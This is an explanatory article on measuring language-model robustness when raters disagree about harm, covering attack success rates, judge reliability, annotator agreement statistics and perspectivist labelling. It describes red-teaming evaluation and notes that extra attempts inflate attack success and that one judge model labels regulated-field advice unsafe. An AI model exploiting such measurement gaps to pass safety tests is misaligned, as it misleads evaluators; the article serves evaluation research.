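# What robustness means when people disagree about which AI outputs are harmful

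## What do robustness and harm labels mean?

Researchers call an AI model robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when someone searches for the inputs most likely to make it fail. Much of the theory comes from work on image classifiers, where a failure is a wrong answer, such as labeling a picture of a cat "dog". For language models, the systems behind chatbots, a failure usually means a harmful output, such as working instructions for a weapon. Harm has no formal definition, so a person or a program has to judge whether each output is harmful, and people often disagree about the same output.

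Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) give an example in *What Counts as Attack Success?* A tester asks a model to write fake news, and the model replies with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. One reader will say that the model wrote fake news on request, which its safety training should prevent. Another will say that the joke would fool nobody and so hurt nobody. Both readings are reasonable, but a robustness score is based on a count of failures, so testers have to count each output as a failure or not. If the test had 100 requests and the model clearly failed on four others, its failure rate would be 5% for the first reader and 4% for the second. With twenty such jokes instead of one, the rates would be 24% and 4%, and the score would depend mostly on who judged the jokes.

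### Average failure and worst-case failure

The ordinary way to score a model is by its average. Draw inputs from the population the model will meet, measure how bad each answer is with a loss function, and take the mean. With $x$ for the input, $y$ for the correct label, $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $L$ for the loss and $D$ for the population of inputs, the ordinary risk is

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,].$$

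If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is just the error rate.

A model can have a very low error rate and still fail every time on certain inputs that rarely turn up by chance. An adversary will go looking for those. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore wrote the adversary into the formula. Let $S$ be the set of changes that the adversary may make to an input. The robust risk is

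$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\right].$$

Read from the inside out, the formula finds the most damaging change $\delta$ in $S$ for each input, then averages the damage over inputs. This is the standard form, although *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) lists three rival definitions that differ in what the model's answer has to match. In the image experiments, $S$ let each pixel shift by a small fixed amount. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the best network of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. They believed this accuracy was a record.

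This formula works well for images. The set $S$ is explicit, and the label $y$ doesn't change. A picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat, so nobody has to label the altered version.

Language models offer neither convenience. Researchers almost always let the attacker write any prompt at all, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out. With images a limit on changes made sense, because swapping the cat for a dog and getting the answer "dog" is no attack. A harmful reply is unwelcome whatever the prompt was, so there is no natural place to draw a limit. The loss changes too. The model has produced new text, no stored answer exists to compare it with, and somebody has to give a verdict. The robust risk becomes something like

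$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{g\sim G}\left[\,\max_{p \in P} J(f(p), g)\,\right],$$

where $g$ is an attack goal (say, getting help with a phishing website), $P$ is the set of prompts the attacker may use, $f(p)$ is the model's output, and $J$ is a verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. The average now runs over goals. The maximum is unforgiving: one output that earns a verdict of "harmful", anywhere in $P$, sets the value for that goal to 1.

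Nobody can try every prompt. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains that even in simpler settings, finding the true worst case is computationally intractable for most practical problems. A successful attack shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. Mathematical proofs can sometimes show that it is no worse than some bound, but most such methods have not scaled to large datasets, let alone to large language models. Testers therefore always measure worst-case robustness within stated limits, such as which attack methods they use and how many tries they allow.

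An attack's success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker is allowed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it receives a certain request, an attacker with one try has a 1% chance of success. With 392 tries against the same model, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and a rival scored 31%; the first drew 392 answers for each goal, and the second drew one.

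### Attack success rates and judges

Those percentages are attack success rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of attack goals for which at least one attempt produces a harmful output. It is the usual measure in red teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its failures, and 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed reported it. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the name can mislead because it suggests a share of attacks. If one of fifty attempts at a single goal succeeds, the usual calculation counts one success out of one. Some authors define the rate over attempts instead, and the two versions match only when each goal gets a single attempt.

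The verdicts come from a judge, which may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model. The judge applies a harm criterion, the rule for whether an output counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues write $s$ for the criterion applied perfectly and $J$ for the judge that testers run. Testers can observe only $J$, although they want to learn about $s$.

Different kinds of judge can reach different results on the pizza headline. The crudest kind searches the output for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful because it finds none. A classifier's result depends on whether its list of harms includes misinformation. A human judge may ask whether anybody could believe the story. Of the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used classifiers, 35 used language models, 14 used phrase matching and 13 used human annotators, with some papers combining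 several methods.

Improving the instrument so that $J$ is closer to $s$ solves these problems if there is only one $s$. Where a law or company policy governs the case, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest treating $s$ as an expert's ruling on whether the output broke the policy. But two competent readers of the pizza headline may correctly apply different criteria.

### From several opinions to one label

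Most judges are ultimately based on human opinions, because people label the examples that developers use to train and check classifiers. Suppose five annotators read the pizza headline, and two call it harmful while three call it safe. The soft label records this split as 0.4 harmful. A hard label is a single verdict, so producing one requires an aggregation rule. The headline is safe under majority vote, and also under a unanimity rule, where an output is harmful only if every annotator says so. It is harmful if one objection is enough. Whether the model failed therefore depends on the rule, even though the opinions are the same. A contested output is one that splits raters like this, with a substantial share on each side.

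(The word "aggregation" also has a second use in this literature. Chouldechova and colleagues mean by it the step that combines several attempts at one goal, which is a separate choice from how to combine several people.)

Aggregation can start within a single rater's verdict, before anyone combines the raters. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a large and deliberately diverse pool of people rate chatbot conversations for safety. In one part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States each rated all 350 conversations, and the researchers then dropped 19 raters for careless work. The raters answered 16 detailed questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and so on. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict unsafe, which amounts to an any-objection rule applied to one person's answers. An "unsure" with no "yes" made the verdict unsure, so the full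 soft label is a split over safe, unsafe and unsure.

The dataset keeps every vote, so later users can apply whatever rule they like. The choice of rule matters because the crowd's majority vote differed from the safety experts' label on 34% of the conversations.

Soft labels need many raters to be precise. Most annotation projects use three to five people per item, according to Aroyo and colleagues. With three raters, the only possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and replacing one person can move the label by a third. With the 104 raters left in that part of DICES, replacing one person moves it by less than a hundredth. A soft label of 0.4 also doesn't show who objected or why.

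### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually summarise how well annotators agree in a single number. Raw agreement, the obvious choice, overstates how well they agree when one label is much more common than the other.

Take two raters who read the same 100 outputs. Each flags 10 as harmful, and they agree on 5 of those. They disagree on 10 outputs (5 that only the first flagged, 5 that only the second did) and agree on the other 90, so raw agreement is 90%. Now suppose both had flagged 10 outputs at random. They would both say "harmful" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both say "safe" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually fill:

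$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44,$$

where $p_o$ is observed agreement and $p_e$ is chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure based on disagreement. It is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, missing ratings and graded scales, which makes it suitable for large annotation projects. For the two raters above, it is about 0.45.

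Both statistics become hard to interpret when nearly all the labels are the same. In each row below, the two raters disagree on 10 of 100 outputs.

| Each rater flags | Both flag | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

Raw agreement doesn't show that the raters in the last row never agreed on a harmful output. Kappa does, but it also falls from 0.80 to 0.44 between the first two rows, even though the raters dispute the same number of outputs in both, because harmful outputs are rarer in the second. Comparing kappas between a dataset full of harmful text and one with little of it is therefore risky. Kappa is also sensitive to small changes. In the middle row, it would have been 0.56 if the raters had flagged 6 outputs in common instead of 5.

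This problem is common in robustness tests, because a reasonably safe model produces few harmful outputs. Wan and colleagues compared automated judges with the labels of one author, who marked 48 of 1,040 outputs as harmful. OpenAI's moderation filter missed 35 of the 48 and flagged 45 that the author had not marked as harmful. With those 80 mismatches, raw agreement was 92%, but kappa was only 0.21. A filter that called every output safe would have reached 95% raw agreement, with a kappa of zero.

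### Three reasons why labels differ

A low kappa means that raters disagree more than one would like, but it doesn't show why. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons for disagreement. They fitted a small set of readable rules to each DICES rater's labels and another to the experts' labels, then looked at where the rules differed.

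Some disagreements arise because raters misunderstand the task. In DICES, raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's last reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had answered well. Clearer instructions and quality checks can fix these mistakes.

Other disagreements come from an unclear rule. A ban on "offensive language" does not settle whether a teacher may quote some. In DICES, the chatbot often changed the subject when a user said something ugly. The experts counted that as safe, but some raters thought the chatbot should have objected, and the instructions did not clearly cover the case. Missing context also causes disagreement. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Their ratings varied widely on a question about which objects the academic literature most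 often documents in self-harm incidents. The sender could have been a nurse or someone in danger, and the text does not show which. Sometimes the rater lacks relevant knowledge. Wan and colleagues observe that an annotator may accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. A better rule or more facts would help in all of these cases.

The last cause is a difference in values. Raters understand the rule and know the facts but still disagree about what is harmful or how much harm is tolerable. More training could remove this disagreement only by teaching raters to give someone else's answer. Oesterling and colleagues say that such disagreement calls for deliberation about how to accommodate the different views. In one of their examples, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. As a group, college-educated raters labelled the reply unsafe, while raters with a high-school education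 or less labelled it safe.

Actual cases can be hard to sort using these definitions. The tea example could also come from an unclear rule about what counts as medical advice. In another of Oesterling and colleagues' examples of differing values, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and a friendly chatbot steers the conversation towards Mount Everest. Millennial raters objected, while older raters were more likely to accept the response. But elsewhere the same study treats disagreement about a chatbot changing the subject as the result of an unclear rule. Oesterling and colleagues concede that their method shows who disagrees about what, but not why, and that the line between ambiguity and values is often blurry. Fixing a vague rule usually means choosing one of the ways people had read it, and those who preferred another reading may still disagree once the wording is clear.

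## How much do people disagree about harm, and why?

People mostly agree about extreme cases. Li and colleagues included six plainly harmful or plainly harmless requests in PluriHarms as a check on their 100 raters. On a scale from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm), the three harmful requests, one of which asked for help choosing a skyscraper to bomb, averaged 92. The three harmless ones, such as a question about tailoring a résumé, averaged 7. Most disagreement is about cases between those extremes, so any estimate of how common disagreement is depends on how many such cases a study includes.

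### Ratings of a chatbot's replies

The conversations in DICES come from people who tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, in exchanges of up to five turns. Aroyo and colleagues drew two samples from a pool of about 8,000 conversations. In the larger sample, 173 raters in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings. American raters rated the smaller sample of 350. The researchers tried to recruit these raters equally from twelve groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups.

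Despite the provocation, experts rated more than 40% of the 350 conversations as benign. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces a mild one, from the larger sample, in which the chatbot only tells a user that they don't have to talk to it.

The harm criterion was broad, though. A single "yes" made a rater's verdict unsafe, even if it meant only that the chatbot had discussed a controversial topic or promoted a brand or a celebrity. Of the 36,400 verdicts on the smaller sample, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

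Ordinary raters flagged fewer conversations than the experts did, despite the broad criterion. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. On 30%, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, and on 4% it was the reverse. The experts wrote rating guidelines as part of their job, so they may have been applying rules that the crowd didn't know. The causes that Oesterling and colleagues found in this dataset explain little of the 30%, because in their examples of misread tasks and unclear rules, the raters flagged replies that the experts had passed.

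Crowd raters also disagreed with each other. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both DICES samples together. Their opening example is a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters, so whether a majority vote would label the reply unsafe depends on which of these groups votes.

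These groups are small (23 and 25 people), so a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 7 to 60 percentage points. Homan and colleagues also picked this conversation as an illustration, so it is not typical. They suggest that Black raters reacted more strongly because of generations of racist violence against Black Americans. That explanation is plausible, but the ratings alone are not enough to test it.

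### How much a rater's background explains

To see whether such gaps are general, Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models, which are regressions that give each rater and each conversation its own baseline. In simplified form,

$$r_{ij} = \mu + a_i + c_j + \beta x_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s verdict on conversation $j$. The term $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how strict that rater is in general, and $c_j$ is how unsafe people in general find that conversation. The rater's background is $x_i$, so $\beta$ measures whether people with that background are stricter on average. Whatever remains goes into $\varepsilon_{ij}$.

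Race or ethnicity alone made no clear difference to how strict raters were, but it did in combination with gender. By the model's estimate, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so. Differences between groups also depended on how severe the conversation was. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of giving an unsafe verdict rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for those they considered extreme. For White raters, it rose by only 11 points.

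Some of these findings are weakly supported. Only ten raters were Indigenous. Homan and colleagues estimate that Indigenous raters with a high-school education or less were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to flag content, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the effect could go in either direction. They also report a strong effect of age but contradict themselves about its direction, so that result is best left aside.

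Race had no clear effect on its own, even though Black and White raters were 34 points apart on the lynching conversation. This can happen because $\beta x_i$ in the formula shifts all of a person's verdicts by the same amount. If Black raters are stricter about a few conversations and no different on the rest, the average shift over hundreds of conversations will be close to zero, and the strong reactions to those few will end up in $\varepsilon_{ij}$.

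PluriHarms has richer information about its raters, who answered questions about their moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI as well as their demographics. These traits accounted for about 2% of the variance in the harm ratings. The figure rose to about 7% when the model could also use combinations of traits, such as education together with a prosocial outlook. Raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, as did heavier users of social media. More educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Features of the prompts, such as the type of harm involved, accounted for about 27%. (Homan and colleagues report 28% to 30% for their predictors, but those include the batch that a conversation came from, and some batches contained more harmful conversations than others. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 2%.)

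The fact that people's traits explain so little of the variance in ratings doesn't show that people hardly disagree. Ratings vary partly because prompts differ in their average rating and partly because people rate the same prompt differently. Only the second kind of variance is disagreement. A feature of a prompt is the same for everyone who reads it, so it can explain only the first kind, and the 27% reflects judgements that raters largely share.

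Most of the disagreement in PluriHarms therefore remains unexplained. Some of it must be noise, because few people use a 100-point scale consistently. Researchers would have to ask the same people to rate the same prompts twice to find out how much. But some of the disagreement is stable, since a model given examples of one person's ratings predicts that person's other ratings better than a model given only averages.

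### Differences between countries

The raters in PluriHarms and in the smaller DICES sample were all in the United States. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reports that most safety datasets are similarly narrow, including the red-teaming data that Ganguli and colleagues published in 2022. Its search of 1,062 candidate records found only eight datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from.

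Saakyan and colleagues grouped the raters into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The zones depend mainly on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Geography matters less, so the Philippines falls into the same zone as Guatemala. They then fitted multilevel models like the one above, with and without the zones. In six datasets, adding the zones improved the predictions beyond what standard demographics such as age, gender and ethnicity achieved.

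The zones had a small effect on average, but as with the lynching conversation, the effect on particular items can be large. On their own, the zones accounted for about 5% of the differences between raters, roughly as much as the demographic variables did, so most of the variation in strictness is among people within the same zone. Yet Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the items are culturally sensitive, meaning that they would probably be labeled safe if culture were ignored, although raters in one quarter of the map of values consider them unsafe.

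The 10% figure does not apply directly to attacks on chatbots, because only two of the eight datasets contain conversations with an AI system. The others cover generated images and texts that people rated for things like offensiveness or hate speech.

Several newer benchmarks try to account for these differences. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) has one set of categories for hazards such as self-harm and fraud, and another for cultural appropriateness, including politeness and local customs. Under the second set, the same content can be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) checks its automated judges against human annotators in seven countries, but it uses only one annotator per country, so the check can't show whether people within South Korea or Spain, for example, disagree with each other. Most of the disagreement that Saakyan and colleagues found was of this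 kind.

### Which harms draw agreement

In PluriHarms, people rated prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime as more harmful than prompts involving psychological or social harm. Li and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to immediate, tangible dangers than to abstract ones. These ratings show which harms people consider worse, but not directly how much they agree about each one.

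How openly harmful a request is seems to predict agreement among raters better than its topic does. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 5,692 seed prompts into eleven versions, from completely benign (level 0) to unambiguously harmful (level 1). In their firearms example, the mildest version asks about the legal steps for buying a gun, the middle one asks whether private sales are really untraceable, and the worst asks how to traffic guns. Human ratings correlated reasonably well with the intended levels (0.59), and raters disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. The topic of self-harm raises harm ratings on average, yet one of the most disputed prompts in the dataset is the question about self-harm in the academic literature.

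Li and colleagues then chose 150 prompts for people to rate, deliberately favoring borderline ones. They aimed to take 64% of the prompts from levels 0.4 to 0.6 and 2% from the two ends. This helps in studying disagreement, but the sample is a poor basis for estimating how common disagreement is, because ordinary users ask many more harmless questions, such as ones about the weather, and many safety tests consist mostly of blatantly harmful requests.

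The selection of prompts also affects the shares of variance. Suppose that ratings of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 25 points around its average. If the prompts are all borderline, their averages might have a standard deviation of 15, and differences between prompts would make up 15² / (15² + 25²), or 26%, of the variance. In a mixture of harmless and blatant prompts, the averages might have a standard deviation of 35, and the share would be 66%, even though people would disagree exactly as much about each prompt. The 27% and 2% in PluriHarms therefore depend as much on this set of prompts as on the people who rated them.

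Another limit of PluriHarms matters more for robustness. Its raters judged prompts and had to imagine that an AI system had given a helpful and accurate response. In an attack test, the judge sees the model's actual response. That response may settle whether there is harm, for instance if it contains nothing useful to a criminal, or it may raise new questions, as the joke about the pizza-powered Tesla did. Disagreement about outputs could be larger or smaller than disagreement about the prompts, and PluriHarms can't show which.

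### Agreement depends on the model too

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) collected harm ratings of model outputs. Twenty-six red teamers wrote 726 attack prompts, half with images, to get help with illegal activities, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Four models, all now outdated, answered every prompt. Seventeen trained annotators then scored the 2,904 replies from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written them. Each reply received about 16 scores. When annotators gave a 1, they also noted whether the model had simply refused.

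Overall agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, but it varied a lot by model.

| Model | Attack success rate | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0.82 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 0.79 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 0.53 |

Claude's replies drew the most disagreement in the table, but probably not the most disagreement about harm. In more than half of these cases, one annotator recorded a refusal and another recorded a reply that was "not at all harmful". Neither verdict counts against the model, so the annotators agreed on everything that affects a robustness score. More than 20% of the disagreements about Pixtral were at the high end of the scale, where annotators agreed that a reply was harmful but not on how severe the harm was.

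The rarity of harmful replies may also have lowered Claude's alpha, just as rare labels lower kappa. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's replies were mostly harmless too and had the highest alpha. The overall alpha of 0.80 may be inflated, because pooling the four models mixes many plainly harmful replies from Pixtral with many plain refusals from Claude, which are easy to tell apart. Three of the four models have an alpha below 0.80 on their own.

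The share of replies that some annotators rate harmful and others rate harmless would be more useful for robustness than an alpha on a five-point scale, which does not provide that share.

### How much disagreement survives clearer instructions

If vague rules cause some of the disagreement, more precise instructions should reduce it. A direct test would give the same outputs to two similar groups of raters, one with loose instructions and one with precise ones. None of these studies did that, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from projects that gave annotators written rules and then measured agreement.

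In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people label borderline prompts, which an automated classifier had given a 35% to 65% probability of harm. Annotators had guidelines and a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". They mostly disagreed by one point, but kappa was still only 0.55 after the researchers merged the scale into safe and harmful. If the two labels were equally common, that would mean agreement on about 78% of prompts. The new labels matched those in the original dataset on only 72% of prompts.

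Two other projects report higher figures. For *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of image generators, pairs of student researchers checked whether each item on a list of culture-specific harms was harmful in that culture and whether it had the two required sources. In *IndicSafe* (2026), eighteen bilingual annotators labelled model outputs in South Asian languages, using guidelines that mirrored the instructions for an automated judge, GPT-4o.

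| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *CuRSE-Bench* | Proposed culture-specific harms | Kappa 0.73 between two people |
| *IndicSafe* | Outputs in South Asian languages | Kappa 0.64 between people and GPT-4o |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Borderline prompts | Kappa 0.55 between people |

We can't infer much about the instructions from these differences, because the tasks were so different. A CuRSE-Bench checker could answer half of the question by checking the sources. Ferrao and colleagues' annotators had to guess what a user wanted, often from a prompt designed to hide it. The original dataset labels 70% of the prompts as adversarial. Many of the annotators' disagreements were probably about the user's intent rather than values, and no definition of harm would resolve those.

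The IndicSafe paper attributes many of the differences between people's labels and GPT-4o's to borderline cases. Its evidence is that kappa rises when near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", count as partial agreement. But kappa rises only from 0.64 to 0.67, which is weak support.

Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons from a dataset that came without detailed guidelines. Any two of the models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the replies, and boredom or fatigue can't explain those conflicts as they might with human annotators. Earlier work had found that language models disagree less than people do about safety, so the researchers expect that using different human annotators would change at least as many labels. This is a rough extrapolation from one category of harm and a few older models.

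A shared rubric doesn't make language models agree either. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares several models that scored responses on the same six questions. Their safety scores were fairly close for responses about violence, although they differed over how culturally sensitive those responses were. Their safety scores diverged for advice in regulated fields. Claude Haiku marked most of those responses as unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The other judges applied that principle less widely. A developer could add a rule about such advice to the rubric, but would first have to decide which judge was right.

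Whether better instructions would help depends on why each rater chose a label. Asking raters is expensive, and people are often wrong about their own reasons, so Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to the labels instead. They used a language model to list concepts relevant to safety, such as "ammunition", and recorded which ones appeared in each text. For each rater, they then searched for combinations of concepts that predicted an "unsafe" label. A typical rule might be that a reply is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject.

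To test the method, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the inferred rules reflected the difference. With ordinary instructions, the rules reproduced 71% to 83% of the five models' labels. They were worse at identifying replies the models had labeled unsafe, and caught only 47% of the replies about drugs and weapons that Qwen3-4B, a small model, had flagged.

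The rules also can't represent a reason for calling something safe, such as a rater's view that the pizza headline was obviously a joke. Oesterling and colleagues chose this design because they thought it easier to list what makes a text unsafe than everything that makes it safe. As a result, the method is better at explaining why some raters object than why others don't. The paper does not estimate how much of the disagreement comes from each cause.

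## Is disagreement an error to remove or information to keep?

Dataset builders must decide how to handle conflicting labels even when they don't know why raters disagreed. The older practice assumes that every item has one true label, which raters see imperfectly, so builders estimate that label and discard the rest. A newer movement called perspectivism keeps each rater's label, because people may disagree without anyone being mistaken. The choice affects robustness scores because automated judges learn from these labels.

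### Estimating one true label

If four people say that a photograph shows a bird and a fifth says it doesn't, the fifth probably made a mistake. Majority vote removes such mistakes, but it gives careless raters as much weight as careful ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a way to weight raters by their estimated error rates. The method was developed to handle errors in patient records, and it works even when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

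The model assumes that each rater has fixed error rates. With two labels, these are the chance of flagging a harmful reply and the chance of flagging a safe one. It also assumes that, once the true label is fixed, raters err independently of each other. The probability that reply $i$ has true label $k$ is then

$$P(t_i = k \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j P(\text{rater } j\text{'s label} \mid t_i = k),$$

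where $\pi_k$ is the share of all replies whose true label is $k$.

Suppose half of all replies are harmful, rater A is right 95% of the time, and raters B and C are each right 60% of the time. A calls a reply harmful, while B and C call it safe. The weight for "harmful" is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076, and the weight for "safe" is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009. Although the majority called the reply safe, the probability that it is harmful is 0.076 / (0.076 + 0.009), or 89%.

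The formula needs each rater's error rates, which Dawid and Skene estimate without knowing the true labels by using the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It counts each rater's errors as if the guess were correct, uses those error rates to recompute the probability of each label, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This can identify careful raters because they agree with other raters more often. In the example, A would match B on 59% of replies, while B and C would match each other on only 52%.

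Now take five raters and 100 replies, with no carelessness at all.

| Number of replies | A, B and C | D and E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | Harmful | Harmful |
| 20 | Safe | Harmful |
| 40 | Safe | Safe |

Majority vote labels 40 replies harmful and 60 safe. Measured against those labels, A, B and C make no errors, while D and E wrongly flag 20 of the 60 safe replies. If those 20 disputed replies were harmful, A, B and C would all have missed them, but the algorithm currently estimates that these three never miss a harmful reply. It therefore gives the disputed replies a probability of harm of exactly zero, compared with a soft label of 0.4. This leaves the labels unchanged, so the algorithm stops.

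*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a software package for such models, notes that EM often produces implausible estimates of exactly 0 or 1. Less extreme estimates would hardly help D and E, though, because the probability of harm would stay below 0.1% even if A, B and C each missed 5% of harmful replies.

The model can also fit the same data by treating D and E as right and the other three as missing a third of the harmful replies. This fit is worse because it requires errors by three people instead of two. If D's group had supplied three of the five raters, the model would have treated that group's labels as the "true" ones. The problem is the assumption that raters make errors independently. If D and E made independent false alarms at a rate of one in three, they would both flag about 7 of the 60 safe replies. They both flag the same 20, which suggests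 a shared standard.

The model's answer is still right if D and E misread the task, as some DICES raters did when they marked a chatbot down for what the user had said. But it is probably wrong if the 20 replies are jokes about a group D and E belong to, even though the table of labels would be the same.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) attributes some of the problem to two meanings of "bias". If the average label counts as the truth, anyone whose labels are far from it is statistically biased. But that person isn't necessarily prejudiced and may know more about the context than everyone else, while the average itself may reflect a prejudice.

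The model is still a reasonable tool where one truth is plausible. The type of tissue on a microscope slide, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and *BayesPath* (2026) adapts the model to estimate how often an AI system mistakes one tissue for another, such as heart for muscle.

### Keeping every label

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) used examples from medical text to argue against the idea of a single truth. They asked crowd workers which relation a sentence expressed between two terms. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers split over a sentence about how people short of antibiotics in the Second World War used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. A careful reader can infer from this sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't clearly state it. The workers' disagreement reveals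 this vagueness, which a single label would hide.

Their alternative, crowd truth, records how many workers chose each option. In their experiments, the pattern became stable at about 15 workers per sentence. They also found that experts' labels were not clearly better than the crowd's. Medical specialists tended to mark relations they knew to be true, even when the sentence didn't express them.

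Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and mostly a matter of consensus. This claim is stronger than their examples require. A vague sentence may have no correct label, but whether antibiotics treat typhus doesn't depend on whether people agree.

Later perspectivists mostly make narrower claims. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers have long scored translation systems against several acceptable translations, and they want classifiers to be scored with the same tolerance. They oppose Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's 2009 proposal to evaluate systems only on items that raters largely agree on, arguing that this hides how hard the task is. In a robustness test, that proposal would exclude contested outputs.

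The comparison with translation is limited. A translation system can satisfy everybody by producing any one of the acceptable versions, but any verdict a classifier gives on the pizza headline contradicts one of the two readers.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the two views can't both hold. Plank keeps a separate category for errors such as lapses of attention. Whether two verdicts on harm can both hold depends on what the label means. Two readers can differ on "this would upset me" and both be right, but "the model should have refused" is a claim about what the model ought to do, so it and its denial can't both be correct.

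*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect many labels and then combine them into one, while strong perspectivists keep all the labels when they train or test a model. One reason to keep them is that the majority labels may not match any one person's judgement. In a radiology study the paper cites, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of cases.

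Even the Dawid-Skene model can count as weak perspectivism by this definition, and *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) classifies it that way. Another survey, *Perspectivist Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, uses "weak" for projects that collect and analyse separate labels but don't train or test models on them. So a project described as "perspectivist" may not train or test any model on a minority's labels.

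### Can models learn individual views?

The Learning With Disagreements competition has tested this since 2021. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe its third edition in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Fifteen teams predicted the soft label of an item, the label a particular annotator had chosen, or both. The 2023 edition covered hate speech, misogyny and offensiveness. The 2025 edition moved to sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference, so it offers only indirect evidence about harm.

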